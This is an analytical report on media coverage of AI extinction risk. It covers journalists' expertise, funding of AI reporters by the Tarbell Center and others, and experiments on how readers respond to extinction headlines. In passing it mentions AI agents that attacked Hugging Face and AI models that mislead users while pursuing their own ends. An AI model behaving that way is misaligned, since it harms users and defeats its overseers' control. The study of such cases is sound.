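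Even technology reporters seldom have technical training. Timothy B. Lee, who has a master's degree in computer science and writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, explained why in an essay that Nieman Lab republished in 2024. Computer scientists can earn more as software engineers, and most readers don't notice or much care whether an article gets the details right. Lee added that rigorous reporters can cost a publication money by dropping sensational stories that would have attracted readers. Expertise on AI therefore tends to depend on journalists who teach themselves, as participants in a German research workshop observed in Leibniz-HBI's *Hype vs. Doom*.

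Researchers have begun to interview people about AI journalism. Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists for *Navigating the AI Hype* about how they perceive, use and report on AI. The Pulitzer Center (2025) interviewed 12 experts in fields such as AI policy and human rights, and surveyed 90 people, for a report on AI coverage. Such interviews can show how journalists understand their work and what experts think of it, but they can't show whether better-informed journalists write differently about extinction.

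Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises the "AI panic", asked prominent AI journalists why it was so much more extreme than the earlier alarm about social media. None of the five whose answers she published in Freethink blamed reporters' ignorance. Three thought the technology itself explained the difference. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that people might be able to do far more with AI than with Facebook. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said AI was "qualitatively different" because it might act independently and improve exponentially. Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, said that long-term fears grew out of real short-term harms.

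Will Knight of *WIRED* stressed that nobody knows what AI will do, and recalled Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind telling him so. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* blamed culture, saying everyone had grown up watching films in which AI takes over the world. Hutson and Heath also mentioned the audience's preference for bad news. Heath added that journalists see their job as holding companies to account, which they can't do by praising them.

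These answers give the knowledge version some support, since several experienced reporters thought strong reactions to AI were understandable. But Weiss-Blatt chose whom to interview and which answers to publish, and she didn't test what the reporters knew. Journalists may also find it easier to blame films or human psychology than their own profession.

Melissa Heikkilä, who had covered AI for four years when she was interviewed for *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'*, blamed the wider media. She said that hype about what AI can do led journalists into "embarrassing mistakes", such as writing about AI as if it were human. But technology reporters make such mistakes too, according to *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 broadcast by Micah Loewinger of On the Media. Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter, told him that he had once adopted the industry's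 vocabulary without thinking, including "rideshare" for companies whose customers pay for a lift. Years on a beat can give a reporter more knowledge of an industry and also make them more used to seeing things its way.

### Three kinds of expertise

Harnett knew the technology industry well but, by his own account, had not questioned its claims enough. A reporter can have technical knowledge of AI, knowledge of the field's people and institutions, or skill in judging evidence without having the other two, but people who argue about reporters' expertise often treat all three as one thing.

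Technical knowledge helps reporters notice when a claim about an AI system is wrong or incomplete. In April 2023 Scott Pelley reported on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a Google AI program had adapted by itself to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Loewinger recounts that Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's documents showed the system's training data included Bengali text. A reporter who knew that companies publish such documents could have checked the claim.

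Better technical reporting can still leave a story alarming. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned their board that a discovery could "threaten humanity". The discovery was Q*, a system that could solve school mathematics problems. Lee complained in the Nieman Lab essay that Reuters hadn't mentioned OpenAI's published research on solving such problems in small steps, which would have helped readers judge the warning. He was right about the missing context, but AI has since made so much progress in mathematics that Reuters also looks right to have treated an early advance as important news.

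**Knowledge of people and institutions** helps reporters judge whether their sources are independent. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt mainly complains that reporters lack this knowledge. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum central to the rationalist movement. Habryka wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. A reporter who knows this might ask whether two executives worried about AI reached their views separately. Reporters acquire this knowledge by spending time with insiders, who may have a stake in what gets reported, as virologists did in the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

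**Judging evidence** often requires no knowledge of AI. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, and television news repeated the figure. The journalist Julia Angwin told Loewinger that a researcher had later put the score at the 48th percentile. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. Any reporter could have asked who was in that group. Lee gives a similar example from *The Washington Post*, which reported a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot without saying how many miles the cars had driven.

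Angwin also described the launch of Devin, an AI programmer that journalists praised based on its maker's videos. A software developer, Carl Brown, repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes, while the video's timestamps showed that Devin had taken more than six hours. When Angwin criticised the hype in *The New York Times*, a *WIRED* reporter replied that the technology would improve. Angwin was right about Devin, but the technology did improve, and AI agents now do a great deal of professional programming. Angwin thinks journalists should assess the present and the recent past instead of predicting the future. Her rule works well for products on sale today but gives reporters little help with warnings of extinction, which they can assess only by examining a forecast.

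In 2015 the communication scholars Matthew Nisbet and Declan Fahy called for "knowledge-based journalism", in which reporters use deep knowledge of a subject to put experts' claims in context. Doing this for extinction warnings would take all three kinds of expertise. A reporter covering Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate would have been helped by technical knowledge to ask what an AI system would need to be able to do to kill everyone, and by knowledge of the field to decide whom else to call. Skill in judging evidence would have led the reporter to ask how Hubinger arrived at his number, which Philip Ball complained nobody had asked.

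### How a simple comparison could mislead

Suppose a researcher collected 200 AI stories by specialists and 200 by generalists and counted the alarming ones. Expertise could appear to have the opposite of its real effect, because editors give specialists different stories.

| Subject | Alarming stories by specialists | Alarming stories by generalists |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidents and safety research | 48 of 120 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
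| Business and everyday uses | 4 of 80 (5%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| All stories | 52 of 200 (26%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

Specialists write less alarming stories than generalists on each subject, but their coverage is almost twice as alarming overall because they write most of the stories about accidents and safety. The totals alone would seem to contradict the claim that journalists' lack of knowledge makes coverage more alarming, but the comparison within each subject supports it.

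Comparing stories on the same subject would not account for who chooses to cover AI. Imagine 100 young reporters, of whom 20 are worried about AI. Ten of the worried reporters and ten of the other 80 become AI specialists. Half of the specialists are worried, compared with one in eight of the reporters who chose other subjects, even though nobody has learned anything about AI yet. People who think AI is overhyped might also choose the beat to expose the hype, which would bias the comparison the other way. The climate journalists who wrote the most may likewise have accepted the science before they took up the subject.

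### A fairer test

A researcher could begin by comparing articles about the same event in the same outlet. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, for example, large newspapers may have run articles by both AI specialists and business or political reporters. Coders would read the articles without headlines or bylines and give each one separate ratings for accuracy, alarm and how seriously it treated the danger.

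The researcher would also need to measure what reporters knew instead of relying on their job titles. Short tests could cover how AI systems work, who the main people in the field are, and how to spot weak evidence. Testing new reporters before they started covering AI, and asking how worried they were about it, would help separate what they learned from what they already believed.

This would still leave editors choosing who covers what. An experiment could avoid that by giving every reporter the same documents and interview transcripts and asking each to write a story. A randomly chosen half would first receive a technical briefing, which would isolate the effect of the extra knowledge. The experiment would also test whether stories from the same sources read alike. But reporters wouldn't be finding their own sources, so it would miss one of the main ways that knowledge could affect their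 work.

Such a study would need far more people than the 20 or so who covered AI full-time in 2025. With 20 reporters, a correlation between knowledge and alarm would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 62, the number in the climate study, 0.25 would be enough.

Comparing reporters could also miss the help that specialists give their colleagues. If an AI specialist tells a political reporter whom to call, both may write good stories, and the specialist's knowledge will seem to make no difference. A researcher could detect this help by checking whether other reporters' articles about AI changed more after a newsroom hired its first AI specialist than they did over the same period at similar newsrooms without one.

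## Who trains and pays AI reporters

Shakeel Hashim guessed that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time in early 2025, not counting fellows of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit he worked for. Tarbell's class of 2025 had 16 fellows. If his guess is roughly right, Tarbell was soon paying more than two-fifths of the world's full-time AI reporters, mostly with money from a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. According to the affiliation version of the claim about reporters, such ties change what journalists write.

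Fellows write only a small part of the news about AI. If each wrote 50 articles during a nine-month placement, 16 fellows would produce 800, while Allaham and colleagues found about 58,000 AI articles a year. The fellowship was also too new to explain the extinction stories of spring 2023, because its first five fellows started that March. Three of them went to *TIME*, which ran its "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover in June, but this doesn't show that a fellow influenced the cover.

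### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Cillian Crosson launched the Tarbell Fellowship in 2022. The first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (Crosson and Training for Good, 2022), sought journalists interested in "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks". More than 950 people applied for the five places, according to an early fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website that connects donors with charitable projects. Since 2024 the fellowship has dealt only with AI.

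Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* describes the current programme, which begins with a full-time remote summer course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, followed by a week-long summit. From September to May, fellows work as AI reporters in a newsroom. Hosts have included CBS News, *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and NBC News. Fellows in the 2027–28 class will earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000.

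Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in donations to the center from 11 donors since 2022. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gave 89% of it. The foundation manages the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%, and a fund for effective altruism projects gave 2%.

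The 89% figure is probably slightly too high, because the database omits several donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. But Tarbell could hardly have grown to its current size without Coefficient Giving.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

On 15 October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, an article by a Tarbell fellow. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits considered the subpoenas a form of intimidation. One of the groups the article mentioned, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell.

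In December 2025, the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

The institute's recorded gift was $150,000, or about 0.6% of the total. That figure understates the link, because Tallinn, a much larger donor, helped found the institute. Readers should have learned of the connection when NBC first published the article. But the connection doesn't show that the article was wrong, or that another NBC reporter would have written it differently.

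The conservative *Washington Examiner* made a broader accusation at about the same time. Its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also cover those topics.

The *Examiner*'s own examples don't fit the charge that donors buy extinction stories. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted AI systems, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Most of these are the present harms that critics such as Natasha Lennard say extinction warnings hide. Only one example, AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is close to the fear of losing control of AI. The newspaper also found a handful of articles about AI's benefits.

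NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. When newsrooms are shrinking, a donor can change what they are able to cover just by paying for one kind of reporter.

Crosson replied to Tani that a "strict firewall" separated Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed "coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Verge*'s parent company also said that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani thought that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a fellow that year, but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's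 work. A media ethics expert whom Tani asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The $10 million pledge

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole programmes and reporting teams. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported its promise to spend that sum by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Tarbell's earlier grants for individual projects were $1,000 to $20,000.

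The first two grants funded work at NPR, the American public radio network. Its Power and Influence team received $250,000 to cover how AI affects politics and money. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, received $480,000.

Roose and Newton had urged other journalists to take AGI seriously long before this grant, so it can't explain how they came to their views. The money can still make those views more prominent in the news by helping the two reach a larger audience. Newton had already worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, *Platformer*, and Roose told Semafor that the centre had not interfered in editorial decisions.

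Tarbell says it has one firewall between its donors and its own work, and another between itself and the newsrooms it pays. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. NBC disclosed it late, which shows the weakness of relying on newsrooms to do so.

### Money from other directions

OpenAI also pays for staff in newsrooms. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million to fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's products. The fellows are engineers who help newsrooms use AI. One fellow at *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, for example, built a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive.

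Engineers don't choose what the newspaper reports about OpenAI, but a newsroom that depends on free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The *Inquirer*'s technology chief said he would much rather process images with the credits than "on my own dime". The newspaper still covered Jacob Coxon's accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, along with complaints about data centres. One article can't show whether the money has any effect, and the same applies to the NBC article and Tarbell.

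The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, pays reporters to investigate AI from a different point of view. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The center's nine new fellows will investigate data centres and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the AI models that governments use to make decisions. Each fellow must also plan how the findings will reach communities and policymakers.

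| Programme | What the fellows do | Length | Money | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship, 2027–28 | Report on AI in a newsroom | 12 months | $75,000–$135,000 each | Coefficient Giving |
| Pulitzer AI Accountability Fellowship, 2026–27 | Investigate AI's effects on their communities | 10 months | Up to $25,000 each | The MacArthur and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network and others |
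| Lenfest AI fellowship | Build AI tools for news organisations | Two years | $10 million for the new round | OpenAI |

If paying reporters makes them share their donors' opinions, reporters funded by Tarbell should write more articles about extinction and those funded by the Pulitzer Center should write fewer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows and now has a reporter who is a Pulitzer fellow, so a researcher could compare the two programmes' effects within one newsroom.

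### Who becomes an AI reporter

Donors could influence coverage by affecting who reports on AI, which topics those reporters cover, or what a particular article says. There is more evidence that Tarbell's money has affected who becomes an AI reporter than that it has affected topics or articles, and that evidence comes from Tarbell's own advertisements. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, which appeared on a forum for effective altruists, said that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" and that people who want to reduce those risks had neglected journalism as a career. A year later, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, which could also describe a sceptic.

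Tarbell also recruits outside effective altruism. The notice *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) advertised the 2027–28 fellowship to business journalists and did not ask applicants to be worried about AI. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the *Examiner*. Newsrooms also interview the candidates, so editors can reject people who seem to be campaigners. Nobody has published the applicants' views, so it is impossible to tell whether the change in wording affected who was chosen.

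Open Philanthropy, the main donor, listed an early $575,000 grant for the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Hashim co-founded a project that put journalists in touch with AI safety experts before he edited *Transformer*, the Tarbell publication in which he compared AI coverage with climate coverage. His ties to the field therefore predate that job. This is a selection effect, like the one that can bring reporters who already worry about AI to the beat.

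Training could still change fellows' views. In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about AI risk among the obstacles to good coverage, and said they were sceptical because few of them had studied the evidence. If that explanation is right, a good course would make fellows more worried by teaching them the facts. But a course designed by people who wrongly believe it could have the same effect by presenting one-sided evidence. Articles written after the course would look much the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to examine what the course teaches.

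### Which subjects get covered

Tarbell openly pays for reporting on particular subjects. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six for Tarbell's smaller grants, including AI companies, government and military uses, jobs, and China. The $10 million programme has a similar list and adds reports on AI incidents and the technology's "transformative potential" (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Neither list names extinction. Reporters could write about it under several of these headings, but the same headings would also allow stories about ordinary lobbying.

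Firewalls usually allow donors to choose a subject. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows standards for American nonprofit news organisations, lets donors support coverage of particular topics while the newsroom keeps control of the articles. The news agency AP also accepts grants from foundations for subjects the foundations are interested in, and calls its editorial control "non-negotiable". Donors can therefore influence which subjects receive the most attention even when a firewall works as intended. Tarbell's answer to OpenAI addressed control of articles but not this influence.

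Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, believes that AI could cause human extinction. But in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), Bernath writes that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with. One reason is that its staff are probably wrong about some things. Another is that if Tarbell placed only reporters who feared extinction and made them write about it, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right!" Bernath adds that editors are much keener on "normal" AI stories.

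The fear of being accused of manipulation is partly strategic, since Bernath says such an accusation would damage the cause of reducing existential risk. But a strategic reason can restrain an organisation as well as a principled one can. The account also fits the *Examiner*'s list, which has more stories about ordinary harms than about losing control of AI.

### What an article says

There is little evidence that donors have influenced the content of articles. Crosson, the newsrooms and Roose deny interference, but they all have an interest in denying it. Donors could affect coverage without interfering. Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay at their newsrooms for another year, so a fellow who wants an extension might avoid offending Tarbell's donors, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

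Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Tarbell fellows have asked him better questions than their senior colleagues and made far fewer factual errors. He made the comparison on Manifund while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. These are one source's impressions of reporters covering his own field, but a researcher could test the claim about errors by having independent experts count them in articles by fellows and by other reporters.

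### What a comparison would need

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of funded and unfunded AI stories. A researcher could separate the effects of training and pay from those of selection by comparing Tarbell's fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, using articles both groups wrote before and after the decision. Tarbell receives more than 2,000 applications and gives candidates a work test, so it could probably identify those applicants.

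Measuring a fellow's effect on which subjects a newsroom covers would require counting all of its AI articles, because an editor might give the fellow safety stories that a staff reporter would otherwise have written. The fellow's articles would then look unusual, but readers would see the same mix of subjects. A researcher could compare how the newsroom's coverage changed after the fellow arrived with how coverage changed at similar newsrooms that asked for a fellow and did not get one.

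To measure the effect on content, researchers could have coders compare fellows' articles, including stories about the donors, with those of equally knowledgeable colleagues, without telling the coders who wrote each one. For instance, Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, so researchers could check whether fellows are gentler on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

One year's fellows would be too few for such a study. Suppose 16 fellows write 50 articles each and mention extinction in 3% of them, about the same share as in the 27-country study. That would be 24 articles out of 800, or 48 if the fellowship doubled the rate. Articles by the same person tend to be alike, and if any two by the same fellow had a correlation of only 0.1, the 800 articles would be as informative as about 136 independent ones (800 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1)). The researcher would in effect be comparing 4 articles with 8, a difference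 that could easily arise by chance.

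## Experiments on how readers respond

Readers are easier to study than reporters, because researchers can randomly assign what each of several thousand people reads. They have used such experiments to measure how much warnings about AI change people's minds, and to test whether worrying about extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI already does.

### Do extinction headlines distract readers?

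Critics such as Emily Bender and Natasha Lennard argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not pick out favourable results afterwards.

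The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and nobody took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans.

Each person belonged to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines about AI with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style or political slant.

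Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be able to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

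The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
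| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving one step up the five-point scale while the rest did not move. The headlines therefore had a modest effect on what people thought AI could do to humanity. In February they also raised the ratings for immediate risks, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

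The May result for impact is the critics' best evidence. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The correction guards against reporting effects that don't exist, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect, as the study did. But the fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. The published figures imply that the true change in June was probably between a fall of 0.18 points and a rise of 0.40. A very small fall is still possible, but one as large as May's now looks unlikely.

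People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean the end of humanity. Some may have imagined something less severe, or rated every serious problem near the top of the scale.

The experiments measured what people believed about AI's effects, not how much attention they paid to those effects. Someone could spend less time reading about job losses and still rate them as likely.

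### Readers, newsrooms and legislatures

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats this result as settling the whole argument. It concludes that Hoes checked the claim that distant dangers distract people from current ones, and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that people who talk about distant dangers do not necessarily become less alert to current ones.

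The critics worry mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but says they do not settle what institutions put on their agendas, what they fund and what regulators attend to. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible.

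A person filling in a questionnaire can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, because a high score for one doesn't limit the score for the other. But if a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI spends four on extinction, it has only six left for everything else.

News organisations are somewhere in between, because they can publish more about a subject when interest grows. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, the number of AI articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 842 a month after it. Even if the share about extinction had risen from 3% to 10%, the number about other aspects of AI would have grown from 128 a month to 758. But a newsroom with one AI reporter working fixed hours has to choose what to cover, and an editor has to choose what goes at the top of the front page.

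The distraction argument also depends on several causal claims that don't involve readers' opinions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions two of them: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this hype and investment draw effort away from present harms. It suggests a simpler sequence, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment to generative AI, which then led to more concern about existential risk. It also argues that more investment need not stop anyone from addressing bias or misinformation, especially when such problems damage a company's brand. But it concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

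An experiment with headlines can't test these steps. Researchers could come closer to testing them by asking people to divide a fixed sum between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination, or by asking working editors to choose five of ten stories for a page. In either case, they could have only some participants read an extinction warning first.

### From one sentence to three articles

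Experiments run before ChatGPT's release found even smaller effects, partly because they used weaker messages. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 American students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. The "social progress" version described benefits such as better medical treatment. The "Pandora's box" version warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand bored staff. A third version included both sets of points, and a fourth included neither.

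The versions made almost no difference. Students who read both sets of points felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was the only significant result among 36 tests, and chance alone would produce about two. With so few students, the experiment would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The alarming version was about privacy, so the experiment also didn't test the effect of extinction warnings.

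Obozintsev also asked students an open question about what AI brought to mind. Many wrote about machines threatening or controlling people, whichever version they had read, and one answered "Robot apocalypse". Obozintsev suggested that films had made these ideas so familiar that another worrying article had no further effect.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a sentence that did mention extinction. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could improve lives, some read both statements and some read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

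| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers only | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the benefits and dangers groups was statistically significant. It was 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08 between the sentence people read and their support for AI. If a reporter's background had a correlation of 0.3 with the sources they used, and those sources had a correlation of 0.3 with the story's frame, multiplying both by 0.08 would give a correlation of less than 0.01 between the reporter's background and readers' opinions.

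Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Images alone had no clear effect, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning beside villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who read about benefits beside images of Alexa and Siri. There were 16 groups, all small, and chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest by about 0.3 points. The combination of words and pictures probably did matter, but its effect was probably smaller than this half-point gap. Editors usually choose the pictures in newspapers, so the pictures' influence on readers has little to do with what the reporter knows.

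Longer texts seem to have more effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles. The 97 people in the "Doomsday" group read excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. The excerpts substantially changed this group's views, and the participants also began to describe AI in more human terms when asked to write about a chatbot.

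The researchers included the Doomsday group mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. Their main question was whether it matters if journalists write about AI as though it were human, which Melissa Heikkilä called an embarrassing mistake. They gave the other four groups neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, with two versions of each. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no immediate effect on whether people feared losing control of AI, expected it to replace workers or thought it good for society.

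In a single reading, then, what an article says about danger probably matters more than whether it describes a program as thinking. But these participants read under unusual conditions. They earned $16.50, spent an average of 38 minutes on the task and had to pass a comprehension test for their answers to count. Someone glancing at a headline on a phone takes in much less. Participants also answered questions on the same topics before and after reading three frightening articles, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected.

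### Telling readers what experts think

Reporters often support an extinction warning by saying that many AI researchers share it. The limited evidence suggests that this may not make readers more worried. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small series of polls in 2024 in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven short texts and gave a new estimate. The text that argued from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates.

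That argument told people that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. But participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A commenter on the post suggested that people had simply moved towards the lower number. If so, an accurate report of what AI researchers think could reassure many readers, even when the reporter intends it as a warning.

The polls are too rough to establish this. The main one had 500 participants, or about 45 for each text. One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute to music production, yet people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts called the work "small and scrappy", and its organisers found many of the answers hard to make sense of.

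Counterarguments seemed to matter more than the choice of argument. In the first poll, each argument for worrying came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After the organisers removed the objections, estimates rose on average. They made this change between polls instead of randomly assigning who saw the objections, so something else could have caused the difference. Still, an article that quotes an extinction warning and then a good rebuttal may leave readers less worried than before.

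Climate researchers have studied messages about expert agreement much more thoroughly. According to the "gateway belief model", associated with the psychologist Sander van der Linden, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raises their estimate of the agreement. The higher estimate then makes them more convinced and worried, and in turn more willing to support action. Critics such as Dan Kahan, who studies how political identity affects beliefs about science, doubt that the later steps follow.

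In the largest test, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their more than 10,000 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not directly increase their support for public action.

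The climate consensus message works by giving people a higher number than they expected. A reporter covering extinction risk has no such number, since researchers' estimates vary widely and their median may be lower than the reader's own guess. However, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which favourable consensus messages about AI increased support for its beneficial uses.

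Telling readers how many experts hold each view may also fail to correct the impression left by two opposing quotations. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. They were worse at telling issues with strong expert agreement from issues without it, and less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy.

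Koehler's main examples came from economics, but the experiment supports the complaint that false balance misled readers about climate science. It also suggests that readers could be misled by an article that gives the results of a survey of thousands of AI researchers and then quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagreeing. They may remember the field as split into two equal camps, when most of the researchers gave answers somewhere between the two men's positions. None of these experiments tested how much a famous name adds to a warning, so they can't show whether a warning from Hinton would persuade readers more than the survey would.

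### From alarm to action

People who become more worried don't necessarily do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

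Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among those aged 18 to 24. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales, this method forces people to choose. They favoured present concerns, so extinction messages seem unlikely to distract readers from those concerns.

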